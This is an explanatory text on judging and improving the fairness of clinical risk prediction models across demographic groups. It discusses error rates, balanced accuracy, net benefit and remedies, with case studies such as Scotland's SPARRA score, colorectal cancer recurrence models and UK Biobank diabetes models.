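Since 2006, Scotland's health service has used a score called SPARRA to estimate each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. General practitioners (GPs) use it to find patients who might benefit from care before a crisis. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, tested the third version, which covers about 80% of the population, on the records of 4.3 million people, counting deaths as well as emergency admissions.

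The score was well calibrated by age, sex, deprivation and place of residence, but its errors varied widely between groups. For example, among people whom the score placed below a given cut-off, those over 65 were more likely to have an emergency admission than those under 25. People in towns also had more unexpected admissions than people in the countryside, though the difference was at most about 1 percentage point.

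The study defines "false negative rate" and "false positive rate" unusually. Its false negative rate is the share of people below the cut-off who were admitted, also known as the false omission rate. Its false positive rate is the share of people above the cut-off who were not admitted, or 1 minus the PPV. Thoma and colleagues preferred the false omission rate because it describes the patients a GP sees labelled as low-risk. The false omission rate is not comparable with the standard FNR, which is the share of admitted patients who fell below the cut-off. If a score put everyone below the cut-off, the standard FNR would be 1 in every group, but the false omission rate would equal each group's prevalence of admission.

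Among people who scored above a given cut-off, a larger share of non-white people than white people were not admitted, even after adjustment for age, sex and deprivation. Among those who scored below it, unexpected admissions were more common in white people. A calibrated score would produce both differences if white people had higher scores than non-white people on both sides of the cut-off.

The ethnicity results are much less reliable than the others, and the researchers excluded ethnicity when they described the score as well calibrated. Ethnicity was missing for 11.5% of people, who were about 20 years older on average than the rest. Some ethnicity data came from the COVID-19 vaccination programme, so people who died between 2016 and the start of that programme were probably more likely to lack a recorded ethnicity. The AUROC was 0.71 for white people and 0.70 for non-white people, but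 0.77 for the whole cohort, perhaps because leaving out so many older people made the remaining patients more alike. In addition, 22% of the cohort were recorded as non-white, compared with a minority ethnic population of about 4% in Scotland's 2011 census.

Thoma and colleagues argue against changing SPARRA to make its error rates equal. Suppose a GP practice has time to help 100 patients and wants to reach as many future admissions as possible. If it replaces a patient at 40% risk with one at 30% risk, it can expect to reach 0.1 fewer admissions. The best choice is therefore the 100 patients with the highest risks, which means using the same threshold for every group.

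This argument is correct if the score is calibrated in every group and every admission counts equally. Calibration is uncertain for ethnic groups, and admissions may not count equally, since the patients most likely to be admitted are not necessarily those whose admissions a GP could prevent. The researchers did not study what GPs did with the scores, and state that they could not identify disadvantaged groups or recommend changes to how Scotland uses SPARRA. They repeated the analysis on the fourth version, a machine-learning model described in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, whose scores are broadly similar.

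### Four models for the same cancer patients

The trade-offs are easier to see when several models are compared on the same patients. Khor and colleagues did this for 4,230 people who had surgery for colorectal cancer at a Californian health system between 2008 and 2013. The models estimated each patient's risk of recurrence within three years, which could help doctors decide how closely to monitor them. Recurrence was least common among White patients (9.5%) and most common among Black patients (13.8%).

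The four models used mostly the same clinical information but handled race and ethnicity differently:

- The race-neutral model left them out.
- The race-sensitive model included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer.
- The interaction model let the effect of every predictor vary by racial and ethnic group.
- The race-stratified approach fitted a separate model for each group.

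The researchers counted a patient as high-risk if the predicted risk was 5% or more. They chose this low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. About three quarters of patients met it, so the false positive rates are very high.

| Group | Race-neutral: FNR, FPR | Race-sensitive: FNR, FPR | Race-stratified: FNR, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1%, 69.1% | 7.9%, 64.1% | 8.4%, 61.6% |
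| Black | 8.3%, 65.0% | 7.0%, 74.9% | 8.3%, 69.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.0%, 70.0% | 9.2%, 75.7% | 8.3%, 85.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0%, 64.4% | 1.6%, 81.9% | 9.5%, 70.6% |

Adding race and ethnicity to the model had much the same effect as using a different threshold for each group. Compared with the race-neutral model, the race-sensitive model missed fewer recurrences and raised more false alarms in every minority group, and did the reverse for White patients. The recurrence rates suggest that it missed about 10 more recurrences and raised about 100 fewer false alarms among White patients, and missed about 5 fewer recurrences and raised about 75 more false alarms among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients.

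Khor and colleagues did not report balanced accuracy, but it can be calculated from their published rates. The race-neutral model's balanced accuracy is 100 − (3.1 + 69.1)/2 = 63.9% for White patients and 100 − (12.0 + 70.0)/2 = 59.0% for Hispanic patients. These are the highest and lowest values for that model, so its range is 4.9 percentage points. In the next table, the last row gives the range calculated this way for each of the four models, and the other rows give the published ranges.

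| Range across groups, in percentage points | Race-neutral | Race-sensitive | Interaction | Race-stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 8.9 | 7.6 | 2.6 | **1.2** |
| FPR | **5.6** | 17.8 | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| PPV | 7.1 | **4.9** | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Negative predictive value | 5.1 | **4.8** | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| AUROC (× 100) | 7.3 | **4.7** | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Balanced accuracy (calculated) | **4.9** | 6.5 | 10.5 | 12.0 |

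Three of the four models look fairest on at least one measure. The race-stratified approach looks fairest by FNR, and the race-neutral model looks fairest by both FPR and balanced accuracy. Ranking the four models by FNR range gives exactly the opposite order from ranking them by FPR range or balanced accuracy range. The race-sensitive model looks fairest by predictive values and AUROC, and it also had the most similar calibration across groups.

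The race-neutral and race-sensitive models also show the conflict between equalizing PPVs and equalizing error rates. The race-neutral model had similar FPRs for White and Black patients (69.1% and 65.0%) but different PPVs (13.0% and 20.1%). The race-sensitive model had closer PPVs (13.3% and 18.1%) but more widely separated FPRs (64.1% and 74.9%). Its predicted risks were also much better calibrated for Black patients, whereas the race-neutral model tended to underestimate risk for high-risk Black patients and overestimate it for low-risk ones.

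The race-stratified approach has the smallest FNR range, mostly because the FNR for White patients rose from 3.1% to 8.4%. The FNR for Hispanic patients fell from 12.0% to 8.3%, and the FNRs for the other two groups hardly changed. Across all patients, the FNR rose from 7.2% to 8.5%. Hispanic patients gained the most, but finding four or five more of their recurrences came with about 130 more false positives.

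Khor and colleagues concluded that including race and ethnicity made the models fairer on several measures, and that simply leaving them out could lead to worse care for minority patients. The results support this for calibration and PPV, but not for the FPR, whose range more than tripled in the race-sensitive model. Several of the measures describe the same errors in different ways, so the number that improved does not show whether a model is fairer overall. A hospital has to decide how much each type of error matters, for example by comparing net benefit.

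The race-stratified approach clearly made false alarms more unequal, but it is uncertain whether it made missed recurrences more equal. The published interval for the FPR range is 2.8 to 12 points for the race-neutral model and 21.1 to 27.3 points for the race-stratified approach, a difference far too large for the upward bias of bootstrap intervals to explain. The intervals for the FNR range are 4.6 to 17.4 and 1.7 to 13.1 points respectively, and they overlap heavily because each minority group had only about 60 to 120 recurrences.

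## Choosing the measure that fits the clinical decision

Three of the four models for colorectal cancer patients looked fairest on at least one measure, so a hospital needs to decide which errors matter most before choosing between them. That depends on what happens to patients after a positive or negative prediction, whom a wrong prediction harms, and whether helping one patient means turning another away.

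### Weighing the two error rates

As in the ovarian example, a doctor who acts at a risk of $t$ accepts $(1-t)/t$ false alarms for each case found. At that exchange rate, the harm from a classifier's errors in group $g$, counted in missed cases per patient, is

$$H_g = \pi_g\,\mathrm{FNR}_g + \frac{t}{1-t}\,(1-\pi_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g$$

The first term is the number of missed cases per patient, and the second converts false alarms into missed cases. A rise of one percentage point in the FPR therefore does as much harm as a rise in the FNR of

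$$\frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}\times\frac{t}{1-t}\ \text{points}$$

A percentage point of false negative rate (FNR) matters as much as a point of false positive rate (FPR) when the threshold equals the prevalence. FNR matters more per point if the threshold is below the prevalence, and FPR does if it is above. An evaluator can therefore work out before seeing any results whether the range of FNR or of FPR across groups deserves more attention.

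The next table applies the formula to the worked example. The classifier's predictions are the same in every row, and only the judgement about harm changes.

| Harm per 100 patients, in missed cases | White | South Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is as bad as 49 false alarms ($t$ = 2%) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| A miss is as bad as 9 false alarms ($t$ = 10%) | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| A miss is as bad as 1 false alarm ($t$ = 50%) | 11.0 | 8.0 | 18.5 |

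South Asian patients fare worst and Black patients best in the first row, but they swap positions in the last row.

### A cancer screen, a risky treatment and a care programme

In a **cancer screen**, patients whom the classifier flags have more tests, and the others go home until the next round. A missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm usually means another appointment and some anxious weeks. The threshold is therefore low, and the FNR range usually matters most. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats extra false alarms as more acceptable than extra misses when a condition is serious and needs immediate treatment. The FPR range still needs reporting, because false alarms often affect more people than misses do, as in the worked example.

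False positives matter more for a **risky treatment**. Suppose a drug has such serious side effects that doctors give it only when the disease is more likely than not. A false positive then exposes a patient to the side effects with no chance of benefit. At this 50% threshold and a prevalence of 10%, one percentage point of FPR does as much harm as nine points of FNR, so the FPR range takes priority. A hospital with this drug would also want a stricter threshold than the one in the worked example, where more than half of the positive predictions are wrong.

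But the FNR can matter more than the FPR even when a treatment has serious risks. Advanced ovarian surgery is a major operation, yet the recommended threshold for ADNEX is 10%, and 49% of the women in the study had cancer. At that threshold and prevalence, a percentage point of FNR did about eight and a half times as much harm as a percentage point of FPR.

A **care programme with limited places** raises a different problem, because almost everyone would like a place. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call predictions used to allocate such places "positively polar", meaning that a high score is always better for the patient. They contrast these with predictions for most treatment decisions, where patient and doctor both want an accurate estimate. In their view, fairness criteria apply to polar predictions, whereas an unbiased model is enough for treatment decisions.

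The harm formula does not fit a rationed programme, because a false positive gives someone help they did not need and the harm falls on someone else who was left out. Suppose the hospital in the worked example has 1,765 places, one for each patient the classifier flags. In both the South Asian and Black groups, 120 patients need the programme, but 244 places go to Black patients and 128 to South Asian patients. A hospital that looked only at the FPR, which is highest for Black patients, would conclude that the classifier treated them worst. The FNR range is more useful here because it compares the shares of people in need who get no place. The comparison works only if the label records need rather than cost.

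Some predictions lead to actions that patients want to avoid, such as involuntary commitment or an investigation for child abuse. The FPR range then matters a great deal, because it compares how often the classifier wrongly flags people in each group. One score can also serve several purposes. Paulus and Kent give the example of estimated kidney function, which doctors use both to set drug doses and to prioritise patients for transplants. An evaluator may need a different measure for each use.

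### The weights hidden in balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy looks like a way to avoid choosing between the two errors, but it contains a choice of its own. Written with counts, for a group of $n_g$ patients, it is

$$\mathrm{BA}_g = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{FN_g}{\pi_g n_g} + \frac{FP_g}{(1-\pi_g)\,n_g}\right)$$

Each missed case lowers balanced accuracy by $1/(2\pi_g n_g)$ and each false alarm lowers it by $1/(2(1-\pi_g)n_g)$, so one missed case counts as much as $(1-\pi_g)/\pi_g$ false alarms. This ratio is 9 for White patients (10% prevalence), 7.3 for South Asian patients (12%) and 5.7 for Black patients (15%).

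White and Black patients have the same balanced accuracy, 0.85. If the classifier had the White error rates for Black patients, it would miss 12 more of them and raise 68 fewer false alarms. If it had the Black error rates for White patients, it would miss 80 fewer of them and raise 720 more false alarms. Balanced accuracy is unchanged in both cases because it gives a missed case the same weight as 5.7 false alarms for Black patients and 9 for White patients.

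Suppose doctors consider a missed case as bad as seven false alarms in any patient. With the Black error rates, the classifier finds 12 more cases among Black patients than it would with the White error rates, but raises 68 more false alarms. This is better overall, because missing 12 cases is as bad as 84 false alarms. Among White patients, switching to the Black error rates would find 80 more cases but raise 720 more false alarms. This would be worse overall, because missing 80 cases is as bad as 560 false alarms. Each group is therefore better off with its own error rates, even though they are unequal.

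Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derived the same weights for the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or twice balanced accuracy minus 1. Youden had described the index as treating the two errors as equally undesirable, but Smits showed that this is true only at a prevalence of 50%. At 25%, one missed case counts as much as three false alarms, and at 75%, one false alarm counts as much as three missed cases. Smits doubted that anyone's values change in this way. In his example, an oncologist testing for lung cancer would hardly judge a missed case differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men.

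The weights also affect the choice between models. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure "improper" if a model with wrong probabilities can be expected to score better than one with the correct probabilities. Balanced accuracy is improper unless the threshold equals the prevalence. For example, in the group of 1,000 patients, half with a 15% risk and half with a 25% risk, a model with correct risks and a threshold of 10% classifies everyone as positive.

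| Threshold of 10% | Correct risks | Every risk halved |
|---|---|---|
| Patients called positive | 1,000 | 500 |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Specificity | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Net benefit | 0.111 | 0.083 |

The model that halves every risk has the higher balanced accuracy but makes worse decisions by the doctors' own judgement of harm. Similarly, ADNEX had underestimated the risk of cancer. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, sensitivity rose, specificity fell, and nearly all the summary measures of classification, a group that includes balanced accuracy, became markedly worse.

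Balanced accuracy is still useful for comparing groups or hospitals where the disease is not equally common, because it does not depend on prevalence as long as the FNR and FPR stay the same. Plain accuracy does not allow this comparison, as the healthy ageing study showed. Balanced accuracy is also useful for rare outcomes, because a classifier that calls everyone negative scores only 0.5, however high its plain accuracy.

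Smits also accepted that the weights can suit a health system. When a disease is rare, the Youden index gives a lot of weight to missed cases, which might suit a screening programme where a positive result only sends people to a doctor. When the disease is common, the index gives more weight to false alarms, which might suit a test where a positive result leads to an invasive procedure. He objected to using the index by default. Prevalence often differs between ethnic groups, so the same balanced accuracy can represent different amounts of harm. Balanced accuracy works best as a rough check on overall performance, alongside the two error rates.

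### A review of 63 fairness measures

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, go further and advise against comparing balanced accuracy between groups. They searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness measures in 42 papers. Only 19 were designed for health care, 33 depended on a threshold, and just one took account of clinical benefit and harm. The researchers sorted the measures into three levels of advice.

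| Measure compared between groups | Advice from Matos and colleagues |
|---|---|
| True positive rate and false positive rate | Use with caution, and report both together |
| PPV and negative predictive value | Use with caution, and report both together |
| Equalized odds as a combined measure | Inadvisable |
| Balanced accuracy | Inadvisable |
| AUROC | Recommended if paired with a measure of calibration |
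| Net benefit | Recommended if there is a clear clinical rationale |

Comparing true positive rates is the same as comparing FNRs, so the first row supports reporting the FNR and FPR side by side. This is good advice because a shift in a group's scores lowers one error rate and raises the other.

The review's reasons for rejecting balanced accuracy vary more in quality. One is that it is improper, which is true at most clinical thresholds, but the review also calls the true and false positive rates improper when each is used alone, and still allows them. Another is that it depends on a threshold. The error rates and net benefit do too, and a classifier that leads to a yes-or-no decision can't avoid it, so the threshold should be chosen on clinical grounds. A third reason is that this family of measures treats all errors in the same way. That is true of plain accuracy, but balanced accuracy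 does weight errors, though with weights that depend on prevalence instead of harm.

The best argument against comparing groups by balanced accuracy is that it discards information. Readers can calculate balanced accuracy from the false negative and false positive rates, or weight the two rates differently, but they cannot recover the rates from balanced accuracy alone.

Equalized odds is a clear condition, but Matos and colleagues object that there is no settled way to combine its two gaps into one number. Fairlearn, for example, offers a choice between the larger range and the average. Definitions also differ. Hoche and colleagues' table defines equalized odds as equal AUROC, which is a different condition. These disagreements don't undermine the condition itself, which an evaluator can check by reporting both ranges. Matos and colleagues' other objection, that equalized odds and equal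 PPVs are incompatible when prevalence differs, applies equally to the two separate rates they allow.

The nine researchers based their ratings on judgement, not tests, and they call for simulations and studies on real data to check the ratings.

### Net benefit in two groups

Net benefit, the number of true positives minus the weighted number of false positives per patient, replaces the weights in balanced accuracy with the doctors' own. It equals the prevalence minus the harm from errors:

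$$\mathrm{NB}_g = \pi_g - H_g$$

Among White patients in the worked example, the classifier finds 640 of the 800 cases and produces 720 false positives. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit is 640/8,000 − (720/8,000)/9, or 0.070. Among Black patients, net benefit is 108/800 − (136/800)/9, or 0.116.

| Threshold of 10% | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of the classifier | 0.070 | 0.116 |
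| Net benefit of calling everyone positive | 0.000 | 0.056 |
| Gain over the better of "everyone" and "no one" | 0.070 | 0.061 |
| Net benefit as a share of its maximum | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The first row shows a much higher net benefit for Black patients than for White patients. Much of the difference arises because more Black patients have the condition, and net benefit can never exceed prevalence. White patients gain slightly more over the best policy that needs no classifier, while Black patients come closer to the net benefit of a perfect classifier. An evaluator who reports a gap in net benefit therefore has to state what the classifier is being compared with.

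Comparing a group's net benefit under its own error rates and under the White error rates avoids the problem. For Black patients, net benefit is 0.116 with their own error rates and would be 0.111 with the White rates, so at this exchange rate they do slightly better with their own. South Asian patients do worse with their own, at 0.079 instead of 0.086. Per 1,000 South Asian patients, their own error rates produce 12 more missed cases and 44 fewer false alarms, a net loss equivalent to about 7 missed cases.

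Net benefit can also differ between groups even when the model is as good as possible. At a threshold of 20%, the two groups of 1,000 patients with exactly correct risks have net benefits of 0.094 and 0.031. Because net benefit depends on a judgement about harm, the evaluator should repeat the calculation over the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable.

### Subgroup net benefit and a gap that narrowed by harming both groups

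Ordinary net benefit leaves out the burden of disease that a group had before anyone used the model. If nobody gets treatment, net benefit is 0 in every group, even though the group with more disease suffers more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, put that burden back:

$$\mathrm{sNB}_g = 1 - \pi_g + \lambda\,\mathrm{NB}_g$$

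Here $\lambda$ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a full cure for the patients whom the model correctly identifies). A subgroup net benefit of 1 means that the group has no burden from the disease, and 0 means that it consists entirely of untreated cases.

The researchers tested the measure on models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years, using 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. The models would help doctors decide whom to refer to a programme of diet and exercise. The threshold was 15%, and $\lambda$ was 0.58, the reduction in risk reported for one such programme. About 94% of the participants were white.

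| Subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people | White | Other | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody referred | 9,801 | 9,679 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| Model that includes ethnicity | 9,808 | 9,690 | 9,597 | 9,435 |
| Gain | 7 | 11 | 25 | 55 |

The gap between white and Asian participants fell by 48 per 10,000 (95% interval 32 to 66). A model that left out ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian participants and was worth 32 per 10,000 less to them than the model that included it.

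The researchers also considered referring a random 5% of people, whatever their risk. This policy is fair in that everyone has the same chance of referral. Every ethnic group has an FNR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, so the policy meets equalized odds perfectly. They report that it narrowed the gap between white and Asian participants by 25 per 10,000, but only because it harmed both groups with unnecessary referrals. White participants lost more because fewer of them were going to develop diabetes, so more of their referrals were unnecessary.

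The size of that effect is uncertain. With $\lambda$ at 0.58, the published formula gives a loss of about 44 per 10,000 for white participants and 30 for Asian participants, which narrows the gap by only 14. The reported narrowing of 25 fits the formula only if $\lambda$ is 1. Both groups lose with either value of $\lambda$, so the example still shows that a hospital should not judge a policy by the gap alone.

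A narrower gap is also weak evidence that a model is fair. In a group where the disease is more common, a useful model has more cases to find, so it tends to narrow this kind of gap even if it works less well in that group. The model without ethnicity still benefited Asian participants, by about 23 per 10,000, but this was less than half the benefit they could have had. Comparing each group's gain with the gain from the best available alternative is more informative than measuring the remaining gap.

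In a second test, the researchers modelled lung cancer screening for 480,488 people and compared fifths of the population by social deprivation. With enough scans for everyone above the 1.5% threshold, the best policy for the most deprived fifth was also the best for the whole population. When scans were limited to 3% of people, the two goals conflicted slightly. Across the best available policies, the benefit to the whole population varied by 0.8 per 10,000 and the benefit to the most deprived fifth by 4.2, so giving more of the scans to the most deprived people reduced the benefit to the whole population very little.

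### When error rates and outcomes disagree

Net benefit assumes that a positive call always leads to the same action with the same average result. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) also models the later steps of care. It studies UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish child under two needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. UTICalc recommends a catheter when the risk of infection is 2% or more. The first version used race as a predictor, and a later version replaced it with the length of the fever and any previous infections.

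The change reduced the gap in sensitivity between Black and other children from 0.44 to 0.14. Of 112 Black children in the test data, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and 7 no longer did. Of the 180 other children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did. The researchers then estimated the expected outcome for each child on a scale from 0 to 1, allowing for test results, antibiotics and resistant infections. The average was 0.950 for both versions, and the change in the gap between the groups was not statistically significant. They concluded that fairer predictions had not led to fairer outcomes.

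The conclusion depends on the outcome scale, which was based on medical bills. A level 3 emergency visit counted as \$900, a level 4 visit as \$1,300 and antibiotics as \$4, but pain and lasting damage from an untreated infection did not count separately. For children without a catheter, the chance of an infection came from the calculator itself, so if the calculator wrongly rated an infected child as low-risk, the missed infection would barely affect the expected outcome. The gap in outcomes fell by more than half, from 0.015 to 0.007, but the test set was too small to show whether that was chance. The study is a good reason to consider more than error rates, but not to ignore a large gap in missed infections.

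### Four views of a fair result

*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes choosing a fairness measure as a policy choice, and that choice depends on what a hospital thinks it owes each group. Suppose the hospital can replace the classifier in the worked example with one of three others, all with the current classifier's FPRs. The table leaves out the small "Mixed or other" group.

| FNR | White | South Asian | Black | Range | Missed cases |
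|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current classifier | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 208 |
| Classifier A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 312 |
| Classifier B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 202 |
| Classifier C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 162 |

Requiring **equal error rates** would mean choosing classifier A, which misses 104 more patients than the current classifier and helps nobody. Critics call this levelling down. Few people who want equal error rates would choose A in practice, but they would have no reason to reject it if they looked only at the range, which is zero. The case for equality is stronger when groups compete for the same places, because one group's advantage is then another's loss. Requiring equality also draws attention to groups that a developer has neglected.

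A **minimum standard for every group** requires only that no group falls below an acceptable level. With a maximum FNR of 0.25, only classifier B passes. With a maximum of 0.30, all four pass, and the hospital can choose C because it misses fewer cases. Matos and colleagues prefer this approach to pursuing equality whatever the consequences. The limit is hard to set, however. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed targets such as a sensitivity of 90%, because the threshold needed to meet them can vary widely with prevalence and specificity, and with it the number of false alarms per case found. A minimum level of net benefit would avoid this problem, although it would have to allow for prevalence.

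Seeking the **best outcome for the worst-off group**, known as the maximin principle, favours B because it has the lowest FNR for South Asian patients. Hoche and colleagues recommend this principle over narrowing the gap when the worst-off group is large or at particular risk of serious complications. They also describe it as a minimum standard, but a hospital that has met a minimum standard can turn to other goals. Maximin requires the hospital to keep putting the worst-off group first, even when the improvement is small and it could do much more for others. It therefore rules out C, although C misses 40 fewer cases than B overall. The principle is also sensitive to chance, since the group with the worst measured rate is often small.

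The **greatest benefit within each group** means giving every group the classifier that works best for it. Here that means B for South Asian patients and C for White and Black patients, which would leave 156 missed cases across the three groups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that this also gives the worst-off group its best result, provided resources are not limited. The range would stay at 0.20 even though every group would be better off. This is the most convincing of the four aims for screening and treatment decisions, where finding one patient's cancer does not disadvantage another. It requires using ethnicity to choose the classifier, which may be unacceptable or unlawful for other reasons.

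It can also lead a hospital to accept a lasting difference too readily. Matos and colleagues warn that a group that benefits less at the start may be the first to suffer when a model's performance declines. They cite a study of American veterans in which a model for predicting pneumonia after surgery became less accurate over ten years, and its accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients. When places are limited, the hospital also can't maximize the benefit for one group without reducing it for another, so it has to decide how much total benefit it would give up to help the group with the greatest need.

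## Reducing a difference between groups

A hospital that finds a real difference in error rates can change the data, the training method or the decision threshold. These remedies address different causes, and the wrong one can leave the gap unchanged or make the classifier worse for everyone.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, split a model's prediction error in a group into three parts:

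$$\text{error}_g = \text{bias}_g^2 + \text{variance}_g + \text{irreducible error}_g$$

A model's error can be divided into bias, variance and irreducible error. If the model were trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of patients, bias would be the distance between its average prediction and the best possible prediction from the same inputs. Variance would be how much its predictions changed from one sample to the next. Adding patients from a group, or giving them more weight, can reduce bias and variance. Irreducible error remains even for the best possible prediction because the inputs do not fully determine who is ill, so only different inputs can reduce it.

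Petersen and colleagues leave out the FNR and FPR because a developer can always lower one and raise the other by moving the threshold. The table lists the causes they discuss and adds this case in the last row.

| Cause | Remedy | What will not help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in one group | Chart review, or a label closer to the true condition | Reweighting, which gives the wrong labels more influence |
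| Too few patients from a group in the training data | More patients, reweighting or a simpler model | A separate threshold, which leaves the ranking as it was |
| The same findings mean a different risk in each group | An input that explains the difference, or a model for each group | More patients, if the model cannot represent both patterns |
| Inputs that carry less information in one group | Better or additional measurements | More patients with the same inputs |
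| Equally good ranking but shifted scores | Recalibration or a separate threshold | Retraining to raise the AUROC |

### Better labels and better data

The first step is to improve the labels, because every other remedy relies on them. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of skin disease in which developers further trained their models on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. This greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours.

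Training on more patients from a group does not always improve a model's performance for that group. In one study, chest X-ray models generally did better for women when the training data included more women. But for some conditions, such as a collapsed lung, models trained only on women still did worse for women than for men. Breast tissue partly hides the chest in a frontal X-ray, so women's images may contain less information. A developer can check whether more patients would help by training on growing numbers of them and plotting each group's performance. If a group's curve is still rising, more patients should help. If it has levelled off below the others, the model probably needs different inputs for that group.

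Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026), in *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, give an example of an input that may need changing. They used the records of 112,872 patients of Dutch general practices to predict hospital admission the following year. About 16% had what Dutch statistics then called a non-Western migration background, based on where they or their parents were born. A cancer diagnosis was a stronger predictor of admission for these patients than for Dutch patients. The researchers suggest that lower attendance at screening leads to later diagnosis, and propose splitting the cancer variable into early and advanced disease. They have not tested this, and one result counts against the explanation. If the model underestimated the importance of cancer for non-Western patients, cancer should have contributed more to missed admissions among them than among Dutch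 patients, but it contributed less.

### Reweighting the training data

A model learns by adjusting itself to reduce its total error over the training patients, so the largest group has the most influence. Reweighting multiplies each patient's error by a weight. To give all groups equal influence, the weight for a patient in group $g$ is

$$w_g = \frac{N}{K\,n_g}$$

where $N$ is the number of patients, $K$ the number of groups and $n_g$ the size of the group. If the hospital in the worked example trained a model on its 10,000 patients, each White patient would have a weight of 0.31 and each "Mixed or other" patient a weight of 12.5, which is 40 times as much. The model would then depend heavily on the 20 "Mixed or other" patients with the condition, and chance features of those 20 could mislead it. Resampling has a similar effect by drawing patients from small groups more often. A third version,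 distributionally robust optimisation, updates the weights during training so that the group with the largest error always gains influence.

Parsons and colleagues tested balancing by training one logistic regression on 84,654 patients and another on equal numbers of Dutch and non-Western patients (13,592 of each). The table also includes a model that used prescriptions instead of diagnoses and one that used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The equalized odds ratio is the ratio of the two groups' sensitivities or of their FPRs, whichever is further from 1, so a value of 1 means no difference in either.

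| Model | FNR, Dutch | FNR, non-Western | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, all training patients | 0.333 | 0.349 | 0.90 |
| Diagnoses, balanced training patients | 0.326 | 0.344 | 0.90 |
| Prescriptions | 0.384 | 0.402 | 0.97 |
| Diagnoses, XGBoost | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.93 |

Balancing did not remove the FNR gap. In the first model, non-Western patients had a slightly higher FNR than Dutch patients but a slightly lower FPR (about 0.29 against 0.32, as implied by the published accuracies). This pattern would arise if non-Western patients received lower scores and both groups shared a threshold, which may be why balancing did not help, since it does not correct for lower scores. However, only about 420 of the non-Western test patients were admitted to hospital, so the true FNR gap could be anywhere from roughly −0.03 to 0.07, and the study could not have detected a modest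 improvement.

The last row shows the risk of choosing a remedy by a fairness score. The XGBoost model has a better equalized odds ratio than the first two models but misses more than four in five admissions.

### A fairness penalty or an adversary

A developer can also build fairness into the training goal. The model then minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda R$$

where $R$ measures how much the groups differ and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. One version of $R$ for equalized odds takes the patients with the condition, compares each group's average score with the overall average, squares the differences and adds them up. It then does the same for patients without the condition. With $\lambda$ at zero, training is normal. As $\lambda$ grows, the model accepts more prediction errors in exchange for more similar scores.

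*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) was the first large test of such penalties on medical records. Pfohl and colleagues used three American databases, ranging from 26,170 to more than 8 million patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They grouped patients by race and ethnicity, sex or age, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. For each combination, they trained neural networks with six kinds of penalty at ten strengths.

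With few exceptions, the model performed worse for every group as the penalty for unequal errors increased. Calibration generally deteriorated too. At full strength, one penalty meant to equalise readmission scores between men and women who were readmitted left those scores further apart than using no penalty.

One exception was readmission at Stanford, where a penalty improved the AUROC for the worst-served group. Without a penalty, the AUROC was 0.66 for Black patients and between 0.71 and 0.80 for the other groups. A demographic parity penalty, which ignores the outcome and makes the groups' scores similar overall, raised it to 0.69 for Black patients.

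These penalties were stricter than a hospital needs. They required the groups' scores to have the same distribution among patients with the condition and among those without it. This amounts to requiring equal error rates at every possible threshold, but a hospital uses only one or two. Pfohl and colleagues also point out that setting a firm limit on the difference, instead of penalising it, might reduce performance less.

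An adversary is a second model trained to predict a patient's group from the first model's internal representation of the image or record. The developer trains the first model to predict the disease while making the adversary's predictions less accurate. If this works, the representation no longer reveals the group, so the first model cannot use ethnicity as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary training with five alternatives, including resampling, distributionally robust optimisation and two adversarial methods. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital to detect four findings, with groups defined by age, race, sex, or race and sex together. On other X-rays from the same hospital, the results were more encouraging than those of 2020. For an enlarged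 heart, ordinarily trained models had an FNR gap of about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults, and the best alternatives closed this gap with a similar AUROC. However, among models that detect a normal X-ray, those with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration.

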